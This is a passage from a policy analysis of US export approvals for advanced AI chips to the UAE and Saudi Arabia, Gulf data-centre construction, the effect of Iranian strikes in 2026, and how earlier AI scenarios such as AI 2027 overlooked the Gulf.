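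| Reported plan for the UAE, G42's fifth | Each year | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Approval for G42, November 2025 | No period announced | 35,000 | 87,500 |
| Approval for Humain, November 2025 | No period announced | 35,000 | 87,500 |

The last two figures could be too low. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a module with two graphics processors, and if the Commerce Department was counting modules, each approval covered 175,000 H100e.

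One year's deliveries under the plan would have equalled about 8% of the world's AI computing power in January 2026. Six years of deliveries, from 2025 to 2030, would total 7.5 million H100e and need 5 GW at the early 2026 ratio of 1.5 million H100e per gigawatt. The Abu Dhabi campus is also planned at 5 GW, so the reported chip numbers are consistent with the announced building plan.

Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* observes that the agreement would give G42 vastly more computing power than the diffusion rule would have allowed. How much more depends on which of the rule's limits applied. Over three years, G42's share would have been 750,000 H100e, which is 15 times the ordinary limit of 50,000 for the whole country but only a little over twice what a validated company could have had. Most of the full 3.75 million H100e was meant for American companies, which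 had their own route under the rule, so comparing that total with the 50,000 limit gives a misleading ratio of 75.

The November approval covered 87,500 H100e, about a third of what G42 had expected for one year. It would have fitted under the Biden administration's limit for a validated company. At the early 2026 ratio of H100e to power, it would use about 60 MW, little more than 1% of the planned campus's capacity. American companies' licences were additional, but the October reports valued those deals in billions of dollars and did not give the number of chips.

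### Licence-free until April 2027

G42 made a further concession in February 2026, when it built monitoring to American specifications into its own data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. The Iran war began the same month, and the UAE could now also offer support for the American campaign, Operation Epic Fury. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited that support when it eased the controls on 10 July 2026, in *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026).

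The text of the change is in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS took the UAE out of the D:4 group and moved it into A:5, a group made up largely of NATO countries and other allies. The UAE is the only member that does not belong to the international bodies in which governments coordinate their export controls, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. Countries in A:5 normally need no licence for advanced chips. BIS kept the requirement for the UAE but exempted the following recipients:

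- Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, may receive the chips without a licence. State-owned companies and government contractors may not.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI may receive them, as may their subsidiaries.
- G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42 may receive them until 6 April 2027, unless BIS announces otherwise.

The rule sets no maximum number of chips for these recipients. The November 2025 figure of 35,000 chips no longer limits G42, and from July 2026 the approved quantity for the UAE has no fixed figure. Money, electricity and Nvidia's production now matter more, at least until April.

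MGX is not on the list. BIS wrote that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications involving the firm, but it put this promise in the explanatory part of the document. Morgan Lewis points out that each MGX transaction still needs its own review.

Under the rule, another company that wants to join the list applies to BIS, and the secretary of commerce decides within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The Departments of Defense and Energy, which review ordinary licences, have no role. Licences for companies like G42 had been contentious, partly because those companies might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system would leave no room for debate within the administration.

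To keep their exemption automatically, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline, or else apply again. BIS did not define the phrase, which could refer to where a company is registered, where it has its headquarters or who owns it. G42 seems to be taking the possibility that it refers to ownership seriously. Its executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, according to Bloomberg reporting that The Next Web cited in September 2026.

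Selling G42 to American owners would secure the chips, letting the company run far more computing power in the UAE without licences than it could under Emirati ownership. But the Emirati state would control less of that computing power, and Gulf governments want what they call AI sovereignty, which Zalayat describes as control over the whole chain from capital and expertise to models and data.

Saudi Arabia did not receive the same upgrade. Humain still depends on individual licences, and so does Qatar, which has asked for less. Morgan Lewis expects the Emirati rule to be the template if Washington extends similar treatment to other Gulf countries.

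### Whether the deals keep China out

Supporters of the deals argue that the Gulf will buy AI infrastructure from somebody, and that American interests are safer if the supplier is American. *From Crude to Compute* (Soliman, 2025) makes this case in the most detail. It is a Middle East Institute report funded by the General Catalyst Institute, the policy arm of a venture capital firm. American companies would supply the chips and much of the cloud software, then use Gulf data centres to serve customers in Africa and South Asia whom Huawei also wants. Soliman estimates that the Gulf could account for 5 to 10% of new AI processors worldwide over the next decade.

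The supporters' best evidence is G42. It dropped Huawei, accepted Microsoft on its board and let Americans decide how it would be monitored. Without the prospect of chips, it would have had little reason to do any of this. Emirati officials have said they decided to go "all-in" on American technology.

In reply, critics cite G42's earlier transfer of technology to Huawei, which helped China's missile programme. The deals have since kept Chinese equipment out of the Blackwell data centres, but Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent still supply data and cloud infrastructure to all three Gulf states. Zalayat expects the three states' AI industries to be the first in the world where American and Chinese technology operate side by side.

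Diversion can happen in two ways, and they need different safeguards. Someone could physically ship the chips to China. Inspectors can look for this by counting the machines, which is easier at a few huge sites than among thousands of small buyers, and BIS already keeps an export control officer in the UAE. A Chinese company could also rent computing time in Abu Dhabi through a front company, which a count would not detect because the chips would still be there. The Italian article *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026) reported this fear among critics of the July rule. Only reliable checks on customers can prevent it, and the public text of the 2025 agreement includes a commitment to such checks but does not describe them.

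Enforcement also takes staff. BIS laid off employees in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. An earlier estimate had found that it needed $25 million more. The think tank wants BIS to publish what it requires of Saudi and Emirati buyers, including American cybersecurity standards and regular reports. Talal Al Kaissi, the chief executive of Core42, has called some of the commentary on the July rule inaccurate. Core42 argues that the upgrade will strengthen AI security, according to *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security* (Combs, 2026).

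No public evidence shows that any of the chips approved since 2025 have reached China. This is mildly reassuring about smuggling, but it is weak evidence about whether Chinese users rent access to the chips, which outsiders would hardly notice.

The argument that chips sold to the Gulf could leak to China has also become harder to apply consistently. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain advanced chips to China. Qatar's Nvidia chips, for example, belong to a generation that Washington has approved for sale to China, so keeping them from leaking through Doha would achieve little. Leakage remains a serious concern for newer chips such as the GB300.

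### Security inside the Gulf

Some critics worry more about the Gulf governments than about China. A data centre that runs a leading AI model holds the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Zalayat notes that Sheikh Tahnoun oversees both AI development and the intelligence services in the UAE, and that a popular Emirati messaging app turned out to be a government spying tool. American companies might therefore hesitate to keep their most sensitive models there.

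*Silicon Sandstorms*, a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that Gulf monarchies could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression or war. The July 2026 rule is relevant to this concern because it lets the Emirati armed forces obtain chips without a licence. Supporters can answer that most of the computing power on the Abu Dhabi campus is meant for American companies, which control access to their own models. But that doesn't apply to chips the Emirati government buys for itself, and a ban on resale to China would not affect how it uses them at home.

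### How much leverage Washington keeps

*Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East*, by two Carnegie Endowment fellows (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), warned a week before Trump's tour that the United States could come to depend on the Gulf for AI as it once had for oil. A government that hosts data centres can threaten to raise their costs, restrict their electricity or take them over, and the owners can't easily move them.

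How serious this is depends on scale. If Soliman's estimate is right and the Gulf takes 5 to 10% of new AI processors, losing them would hurt the companies involved, but the United States would still have most of its computing power elsewhere. The threat would be greater if a single company concentrated its work there. The diffusion rule's 7% limit would have prevented that, but no other limit replaced it when the rule was withdrawn.

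Washington keeps some leverage of its own. The Gulf needs new chips every few years, along with software updates and spare parts, and BIS can change its list of approved recipients. The April 2027 deadline has led G42 to discuss giving up majority ownership. The Next Web says each concession has secured only temporary permission, which is true for G42. But the exemptions for the Emirati government and the eight American companies have no end date, so Washington has given up much of the pressure it could ordinarily put on them through case-by-case licensing.

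The two sides disagree most sharply about whether the Gulf had a real alternative. Soliman writes that China can't yet supply advanced chips for sites of a gigawatt or more, and that the United States should use this period to tie the Gulf to its technology. Critics can accept this and conclude that Washington should have asked for more, since a buyer with no other source of gigawatt-scale equipment has little bargaining power. Yet Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the United States received for the July upgrade.

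Both conclusions depend on how long the American lead lasts. If China catches up within a few years, as Soliman thinks possible, early deals could keep customers who might otherwise leave. If it doesn't, American companies would have lost some sales through slower approvals and stricter conditions, but Washington would have lost very little. *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift*, from Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy, called the Trump policy a gamble on this point and took no position on which approach was right. The G42 case supports a middle position. The company made its most important break with China while the Biden administration was still withholding most chips, so strict controls did not drive it to Huawei, but it was also expecting those controls to ease.

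### The Trump family's crypto company

Some critics suspect that the UAE also offered business to World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that Trump and his sons launched in September 2024. The company issues USD1, a stablecoin, or digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. MGX used USD1 to pay for its $2 billion investment in Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC report. The issuer of a stablecoin invests the dollars it receives and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation.

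Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, says the royal behind G42 and MGX also secretly bought 49% of World Liberty. She says the president's financial disclosure shows a $263 million gain from the deal. In a report, the committee's Democratic staff count at least ten decisions since the investment that benefited the UAE, including decisions on chip access and arms deals, and raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme.

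World Liberty denies that the investment had anything to do with chip policy and says that Trump took no part in the deal. The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Trump told reporters in February 2026 that he did not know about the investment and that his sons were handling the business.

The payments create an obvious conflict of interest, but they don't prove that the administration gave anything in return. CNBC found no evidence in the July rule that the dealings had influenced it. The staff report's count of ten favourable decisions can't establish a motive, because it leaves out decisions that went the other way, such as the exclusion of G42 in October 2025 and the deadline in the July rule. The allegations concern Emirati investors, yet Humain received the same number of chips as G42 on the same day in November 2025. The administration's general policy of selling chips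 to the Gulf is a simpler explanation for that month's approvals.

The July 2026 upgrade is harder to judge in this way, because the UAE received it and Saudi Arabia did not. The UAE's help in the Iran war, which BIS gave as a reason, could explain the difference. BIS gave no reason for singling out MGX for favourable review. On the day of the announcement, Warren called for Kessler and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to answer questions from Congress about the decision.

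## What has been built, and what the 2026 war changed

A company with permission to buy chips still needs a building with enough electricity and cooling to run them. Khazna, G42's construction company, finished the first two such buildings on the Abu Dhabi campus about nineteen months after Trump's visit, and Humain has begun work at several Saudi sites.

### Why developers wanted Gulf sites

Cheap electricity is the best-known attraction. Most Gulf power stations burn domestic gas, which governments have traditionally sold to them well below the market price, and power from new solar and wind plants there is among the cheapest anywhere. In October 2025 the Saudi state power buyer awarded contracts for a 1.4 GW solar plant at 1.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and a 1.5 GW wind farm at a record low of 1.3 cents, according to Alexander's paper for the Baker Institute, a policy centre at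 Rice University.

Cheaper electricity alone would hardly justify moving a data centre across the world. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kWh. If each kWh cost 4 cents less in the Gulf than elsewhere, the owner would save about $350 million a year. That is a little over 1% of the $30 billion cost of Stargate UAE, which has the same planned capacity, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

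Getting the power early is worth more. If half of that $30 billion goes on chips that stay competitive for five years, each year's wait for a grid connection wastes $3 billion. Gulf governments can promise early power because state-owned companies control most generation and distribution and sign long-term supply contracts. Alexander writes that large energy projects in the Gulf can go from conception to operation within a few years, much faster than in the United States.

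Governments can also redirect projects that are already under way. In October 2025 Masdar, Abu Dhabi's renewable energy company, began building a 5.2 GW solar plant with a 19 GWh battery. Masdar originally planned to use the power to make hydrogen and ammonia for export, but most of it will now go to data centres. The battery could deliver 1 GW for 19 hours, enough to power a site the size of Stargate UAE overnight.

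Developers also meet almost no local resistance. Land is plentiful, subsidies shield households from higher electricity prices, and political protest is rare. In the United States, local campaigns have blocked or delayed dozens of data centres worth tens of billions of dollars. Gulf state funds will also share the cost. Saudi Arabia's fund has lent Humain money for chips and grid connections.

The last attraction is location. Cables through the region carry about a fifth of the world's data, so a Gulf site can answer users in Africa, Central Asia and Eastern Europe with less delay than an American one. When it announced the Abu Dhabi campus, the U.S. Department of Commerce said that nearly half of the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE. Being close to users helps with inference but makes no difference to a training run, and the Gulf is far from users in the Americas.

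### What counts against them

Heat raises a data center's electricity bill. Engineers measure the effect with power usage effectiveness, the total electricity a site uses divided by the amount that reaches the computers. Alexander cites an average of 1.8 for the Gulf and 1.54 for the world. For every 100 MW of computing, an average Gulf site draws 180 MW, compared with 154 MW at the world average, so its electricity has to be about 14% cheaper per unit for the bill to be the same.

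Gulf prices probably make up for that. The averages also describe existing sites, and new ones can use less power because liquid cooling can cut the electricity used for cooling by about 40%. If cooling accounts for most of the extra 80 MW, a Gulf site with liquid cooling would use roughly as much power as today's world average. Fresh water is scarcer, and saving it usually means using more electricity. Neither problem rules the region out, and Singapore also became a data-centre hub in a hot climate.

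The cables are a more serious weakness because so many of them run through the Red Sea. In February 2024 the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, sank the cargo ship *Rubymar*, and its dragging anchor cut three cables. The Houthi threat had also stopped work on the Red Sea part of 2Africa, a very large cable that Meta is laying around Africa. In February 2026 Gulf companies announced two new routes through Syria and Iraq, worth a combined $1.5 billion. These would reduce dependence on the Red Sea, but they cross two countries that have only recently become more stable.

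Security hardly featured in the sales pitch before 2026, because the Gulf states had long marketed themselves as safe havens. Investors might have remembered the 2019 attack on Saudi oil facilities, but no military had yet attacked a large cloud company's data centre.

### The Abu Dhabi campus: from 5 GW to 200 MW

The original plan was for a single 10-square-mile site powered by nuclear, solar and gas. A 5 GW campus would need almost all the output of a plant like Barakah, the UAE's only nuclear power station, which has a capacity of 5.6 GW. G42 and its partners gave no completion date for the full campus, but G42 said in October 2025 that the first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would take three years.

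The target date for the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE has shifted within 2026. The partners first promised the capacity for that year, without naming a quarter. Kamel (2025), in *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, then reported that Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the head of Mubadala, had promised completion in the third quarter. At that time more than 5,000 people were working on the site and had poured over 100,000 cubic metres of concrete. By June 2026 the expected date was "before the end of this year", according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). In September Khazna said it would start running the 200 MW in the fourth quarter, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg report in Arabic.

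By December Khazna had finished the two buildings but had only started to commission them. The project can still just meet the first promised date, but it has missed Al Mubarak's by at least two months. The war is an obvious possible cause of the delay, though large building projects often run a few months late in peacetime.

The next deadline, completing Stargate UAE by October 2028, is much harder. G42 and its partners took about nineteen months to put up buildings for 200 MW, and they would need to add 800 MW in the following 22 months. This is possible if they work on several buildings at once, and the first nineteen months also included preparing the site. Telecompaper reported in December that the developers were already mobilising for the next phase. At the pace of the first 200 MW, however, the full 5 GW would take about 40 years.

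A finished data centre also needs a tenant. OpenAI has scaled back its plans for Stargate sites in other countries and dropped the name from newer projects, and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus reportedly no longer uses it either. OpenAI says it is making good progress in the UAE, so the name change may mean little. But G42 has not built an earlier 1 GW project, a data centre in Kenya that it and Microsoft proposed in May 2024. That plan appeared to be on hold by early 2026.

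Besides the campus, Khazna is about to deliver a 100 MW AI data centre in the emirate of Ajman, according to Nagraj. It is half the size of the campus's first phase and has attracted far less attention.

### Humain's sites

Humain has several sites and many partners, which makes its capacity harder to count. Its main target is 6.6 GW by 2034, with an interim target of 1.9 GW by 2030. It has also announced 500 MW with xAI, 1 GW with Cisco and AMD, and up to 1 GW with the Saudi telecommunications company stc. Adding these figures would count some capacity twice, because the same building can appear in agreements with both a chip supplier and a tenant.

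Within two months, a reader could find the Oxagon campus on the Red Sea described in the news as 1,500, 100 or 50 MW. The full campus is planned at 1,500 MW, but Humain and DataVolt have begun only the first 100 MW. In October 2026 the cloud company Nebius signed a preliminary agreement to take up to 50 MW of that, according to Telecompaper's *Nebius signs up for Humain, DataVolt project at Oxagon mega campus*.

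Other projects are at earlier stages:

- In August 2026 Humain enlarged a contract with the Saudi company Al-Moammar to design and build data centres from 50 MW to 250 MW, in phases (Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026)).
- In September it chose a contractor for the infrastructure of a 6 GW campus (MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026)). The arrangement is "early contractor involvement", in which a builder helps to plan a project before the parties settle the full construction contract.
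- In October it invited bids for a 100 MW site in Riyadh at an estimated $1 billion, with an option to expand to 200 MW (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).

If the Al-Moammar contract, the Riyadh tender and the first part of Oxagon don't overlap, they total 450 MW, or 7% of the 6.6 GW target. Paying a contractor for early planning of the 6 GW campus, by contrast, doesn't commit anyone to building it.

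Some of Humain's computing power is already running. The company's chief executive, Tareq Amin, posted photographs of the first advanced Nvidia chips arriving in January 2026. Humain, AMD and Cisco said in August that a system of AMD chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to Telecompaper's *AMD, Cisco and Humain say Saudi AI infrastructure goes live*.

Humain's October 2026 expansion of its Nvidia deal covers up to 84 MW of AI computing capacity. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported that 50 MW would go to an unnamed American customer. According to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026), installation of the first 14 MW, with about 6,000 Blackwell chips, should start in the last quarter of 2026. The other 70 MW, with about 21,000 newer Vera Rubin chips, should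 follow in the summer of 2027, subject to final agreements. The same article adds that Humain did not say whether the expansion counts towards its earlier targets.

Those targets were far larger. In May 2025 Humain planned up to 500 MW with Nvidia over five years, and that November it spoke of up to 600,000 Nvidia chips in Saudi Arabia and the United States within three years. The October expansion would supply 17% of the 500 MW, or less than 5% of the 600,000 chips. Humain would rent out most of the expansion and keep only 20 MW of the newer chips for its own cloud service.

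### The Saudi grid

The Saudi state is financing electricity connections well ahead of chips. In November 2026, Humain signed two loan agreements with the National Infrastructure Fund worth up to $667 million, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). One loan, up to $293 million, is for about 25 MW of chips. The other, up to $373 million, is for substations, power lines and connections that could serve 1 GW, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026).

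Nexithon Technologies takes the split as evidence that Saudi Arabia is short of timely power connections rather than chips. The sequence also has a simpler explanation, since large transformers take two to four years to arrive and a developer therefore has to order them first. The grid loan equals only about 1% of the cost of Stargate UAE, which has the same planned capacity, so it keeps open the option of building a gigawatt without committing the kingdom to do so.

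The loans also show that announced funding can take a long time to arrive. Alexander lists $1.2 billion as provided to Humain by the same fund in January 2026, but that was a non-binding framework. Ten months later, binding agreements covered just over half of it.

Saudi Arabia has enough electricity overall. Even 6.6 GW of data centres would use only about 16% of what its grid now delivers, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), a newswire article drawing on ministry figures. Getting that electricity to a particular site takes longer, since each project needs a feasibility study, a connection point, larger substations and final acceptance by the grid operator. This qualifies Alexander's point about speed, because a Gulf government can approve a project quickly, but the project still has to wait for transformers like any other.

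The operating capacity of all Saudi data centres, including those that don't run AI, rose from 68 MW in 2021 to 440 MW at the end of 2025 and 467 MW in early 2026, according to the ministry. The increase averaged 93 MW a year up to 2025. To reach its national target of 1.5 GW by the end of 2030, the kingdom would have to add about 217 MW a year, more than twice as much. Humain's own target for 2030 is higher than the national one.

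### Announced, approved and operating capacity

The chips that G42 and Humain could each buy from November 2025 would need about 60 MW for each company at the early 2026 ratio of computing power to electricity, or about 80 MW at the ratio implied by Humain's plan to run 6,000 Blackwell chips on 14 MW. The table gives both estimates and shows construction separately, because a building under construction is neither approved nor operating capacity.

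| Project | Announced | Approved for chips | Construction | Operating by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi campus | 5 GW, no date | G42: 60–80 MW in November 2025, no fixed limit since July 2026. American companies: total unknown | 200 MW in commissioning | None reported |
| Stargate UAE, part of the campus | 1 GW by late 2028 | Included above | The same 200 MW | None reported |
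| Humain, all sites | 6.6 GW by 2034 | 60–80 MW in November 2025 | 100 MW begun at Oxagon, 250 MW contracted | AMD system running, size unclear |
| Oxagon, part of Humain's plans | 1.5 GW | Included above | 100 MW begun | None reported |
| Saudi Arabia, all data centres | 1.5 GW by 2030 | Not applicable | Not counted | 467 MW in early 2026, including non-AI sites |
| Qatar, Qai and Brookfield | $20 billion, implying several GW | Unknown | None reported | None reported |

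The rows overlap, so their sum would be meaningless. The fifth row counts ordinary data centres, which makes the Gulf look further along in AI than it is. The region had around 1 GW of data-centre capacity installed or under construction at the end of 2024, about 40% each in the UAE and Saudi Arabia, and most of it did conventional cloud work. Once the Abu Dhabi buildings open, their 200 MW will equal about 2% of the power that the world's AI chips needed in January 2026.

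### The war, from February to September 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February. Within hours, Iran struck back at all six Gulf Cooperation Council states. On the second day of the war, an Iranian Shahed-136 drone hit an Amazon Web Services site in Dubai. Alexander describes this as the first military attack on a hyperscaler's data centre. The strike caused structural damage and fires, and the fire suppression then flooded parts of the site. Nearby strikes disrupted a second site in Dubai and one in Bahrain. Reuters later reported that all three were damaged.

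Cloud companies divide each region into "availability zones" with separate power and network connections, so that a fire or power cut in one leaves the others working. The March attacks impaired two of Amazon's three zones in the UAE at the same time, so backups in the same country offered much less protection than they do against accidents. Banks, payment services and other businesses lost access to their systems, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East.

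Iran said the sites were legitimate targets because the US military used Amazon's systems for intelligence work. Iranian media also threatened Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and other American companies, several of which are partners in the Abu Dhabi campus or might use it. On 24 March drone activity disrupted Amazon's services in Bahrain again.

In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a potential target. They published a video with a map purportedly showing the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The exact location had not been public until then. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that it was near Al Dhafra Air Base, outside Abu Dhabi. The base hosts American troops, and Iran had already attacked it. American forces might help to defend a data centre there, but their presence also gives Iran a reason to attack the area.

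The threat continued after the spring. Al-Eqtisadiah reported that satellite images in July showed damage to two Amazon sites in Bahrain after Iran said it had fired missiles at them. Iran and the United States exchanged more strikes around the start of September, and Amazon's cloud services in the region had still not fully recovered that month.

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plan for the campus. Its six sources included an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them said the project would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first gigawatt would go ahead near the air base with some extra protection, and the rest would probably go to several other sites. Officials were considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, and underground buildings. The most sensitive data,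 such as the military's, might be stored inside mountains.

G42 replied that work on the campus was progressing as planned and that its details were "subject to continuous review". This reply and the Reuters report could both be true, since G42 could be building the first phase on schedule while the government redraws the rest. The completion of the two buildings in December supports G42's account of the first phase. The evidence that plans for the other 4 GW are being redrawn is still a report from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the authorities were to a new plan or how it would affect costs and dates.

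Spreading the sites out would limit what one missile could destroy, but every location would need its own grid connection, cooling and guards. Inspectors looking for missing chips would have more places to visit, which weakens one of the arguments for selling chips to a few huge sites. Companies that want to train one model on all the chips would have to link them over longer distances. The UAE's mountains are in the north and east, among the parts of the country closest to Iran, so computers moved there would still be in range and would rely on the rock for protection. Building underground would at least help with cooling.

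Foreign companies have reacted less uniformly than the governments. An adviser to data-centre operators told Bloomberg that local investors were undeterred, while international ones were split between carrying on much as before and waiting. Winston Ma, a New York University professor who invests in AI, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the projects could become high-tech real estate without servers. Yet Amazon, whose sites Iran had hit, announced around the same time that it would provide a modest amount of capacity, up to 50 MW, in a Saudi "AI zone" by 2028.

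### What one specialist kept and changed

The war also tested the case for the Gulf that Alexander had just drafted. His February draft named seven advantages: leadership, capital, energy, talent, geography, the business environment and international relationships. The paper published in April kept all seven and his main conclusion. It also added a section on the war, in which he wrote that he had found no announcement of a cancelled domestic AI project.

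He changed his assessment of several of the advantages. The business environment had depended on a reputation for stability, which the attacks damaged. Recruiters reported that technology vacancies and applications had both fallen sharply, a problem for countries that import most of their engineers. The war had also delayed work on undersea cables. The availability of capital now varied more from state to state. His rough forecasts in March showed large budget deficits for Kuwait, Bahrain and Qatar. Iranian strikes had disabled a fifth of Qatar's capacity to export liquefied gas, and it would take at least three years to restore. The UAE might still run a surplus, and Saudi Arabia could send much of its oil around the blocked Strait of Hormuz.

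The Gulf's disadvantage is probably greater than Alexander suggested. Alexander argued that cheap drones could threaten data centres in any country, so stronger defences might become a normal cost everywhere. But the site beside Al Dhafra has to withstand a neighbouring state's missiles, whereas one in Texas may need protection against a drone launched by a terrorist from a nearby field.

He argued, more usefully, that confidence would depend on how the war ended. A credible agreement could restore it quickly, while repeated rounds of bombing would leave a lasting risk of attacks on the Gulf. The strikes in July and September were closer to the second case. Construction continued anyway, which supports his view that Gulf leaders would stay committed. It is weaker evidence about foreign companies, because Gulf states and their own firms were driving most of the work.

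He also expected the danger to make sites farther from Iran more attractive, and thought Oxagon was the best placed of the planned campuses. Humain and DataVolt began building there within five months of the paper's publication, and Nebius signed its preliminary agreement soon afterwards. But the plan for Oxagon dates from February 2025, a year before the war, so the companies may have gone ahead for reasons unrelated to Iranian missiles.

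## What published scenarios said about the Gulf

The plan for the Abu Dhabi campus became public on 15 May 2025. A fair test of whether scenario writers overlooked the Gulf should use texts from before that day, because later writers could have copied the news.

Three such texts are *What 2026 looks like* (August 2021), *Global Trends 2040* (2021) and *AI 2027*. Daniel Kokotajlo wrote the first before he led the writing of *AI 2027*. The second is by the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in the American intelligence community. The council publishes a Global Trends report every four years to help each new administration plan ahead, and AI is only one of the report's many subjects.

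The UK Government Office for Science's scenarios for frontier AI (2023), the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, and L Rudolf L's *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* also belong in the comparison but have not been checked.

The table also grades the region's role, since a text can mention a place that plays no part in its story. The Gulf is absent if neither its states nor the phrase "Middle East" appears, and background if the text mentions the region but it doesn't matter to any other actor. A higher grade would require other actors to need something located there, and the highest grade would require a decision made there to change the story.

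| Text | Gulf states | "Middle East" | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| *What 2026 looks like*, story for 2022 to 2026 | No mention | No mention | Absent |
| *Global Trends 2040*, summaries of all five scenarios | No mention | No mention | Absent |
| *Global Trends 2040*, full text of "Separate Silos" | No mention | "widespread insecurity across Africa, the Middle East, and South Asia" | Background |
| *Global Trends 2040*, full texts of the other four scenarios | Not checked | Not checked | None |
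| *AI 2027*, story, notes and appendices | No mention | "a new war in the Middle East"; "growing irrelevance in global affairs" | Background |
| Government Office for Science scenarios | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| Intelligence Rising | Not checked | Not checked | None |
| *A History of the Future, 2025–2040* | Not checked | Not checked | None |

The three graded texts give a consistent result, but they are a small sample. Kokotajlo wrote or co-wrote two of them, and the third is not mainly about AI. The evidence here that AI scenarios left out the Gulf therefore comes from one writer and his collaborators. All three texts are also famous, and less famous scenarios might have treated the region differently. If an Emirati decision changes the outcome in any unchecked scenario, the claim is not true of scenarios in general.

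Kokotajlo and colleagues may well have considered the Gulf and decided that it didn't matter enough to include. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out how governments and companies might respond to events, took comments from more than 100 people, and explored many other versions of the story that they did not publish. At least some of their omissions are deliberate, since they explain in a note that they skipped some of the fictional company's AI releases for brevity. They also link twice to Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essays, which had warned against building large AI clusters in the Middle East.

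### Two outlooks from 2021

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like* one year at a time, from 2022 to 2026, treating each year's events as fact when he wrote the next. In his story, the United States and China are in a "full-on chip battle" by 2024, with export controls and tariffs. He wrote this more than a year before Washington restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and he and colleagues later listed the prediction among his successes.

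Kokotajlo's scenario did not extend the controls to countries that might pass chips on to China, which would have brought in the Gulf. Predicting that extension in 2021 would have been harder than it looks in hindsight, because he would have had to guess the first set of controls correctly and then guess how officials would extend them.

AI companies in his story would also have little need for Gulf sovereign wealth or a 5 GW campus. The largest training runs of 2023 cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and after that companies mostly stop making their models bigger. By 2025, a run that would have cost $1 billion in 2020 costs $10 million. Investors do put a lot of money into chip factories in 2026, but Kokotajlo doesn't say who they are. The political divisions he describes for that year are on the internet, which has split into four territories controlled by the Western left, the Western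 right, the Chinese Communist Party and Vladimir Putin.

Kokotajlo expected reality to diverge quickly from his 2021 scenario. He asked anyone who held this against him to produce a scenario from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate. That is a reasonable reply to complaints about how the scenario treated the Gulf, since ChatGPT was still more than a year away. It is a weaker defence of *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, because by then MGX had joined Stargate and the UAE had made its $1.4 trillion pledge.

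The five scenarios in *Global Trends 2040* cover a much wider range of futures. The National Intelligence Council's summaries, in *Welcome to Global Trends 2040*, mainly feature the United States and its allies, China, Russia and the European Union. In one scenario, "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily while competing for technological dominance. The summaries mostly refer to smaller countries in phrases such as "regional players".

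"Separate Silos", a scenario in the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Scenarios for 2040*, comes closest to the Gulf's later position. It describes a world in which states put up trade barriers and form blocs around the United States, China, the EU, Russia and India. Smaller powers join a bloc for protection and to pool their resources. The UAE has since done something similar by giving up some Chinese suppliers in return for American chips. But the scenario places the Middle East among the regions that economic stagnation makes insecure, and it does not separate the region's rich oil exporters from its poorer states. Advances in AI and energy technology help "some states" to adapt, but the scenario does not name them.

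The report also has regional forecasts, listed in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Middle East & North Africa*, that are separate from the scenarios, so a low grade for the scenarios does not apply to everything the analysts thought about the region. The analysts also warned readers that they had chosen to focus on global, long-term trends and had left things out.

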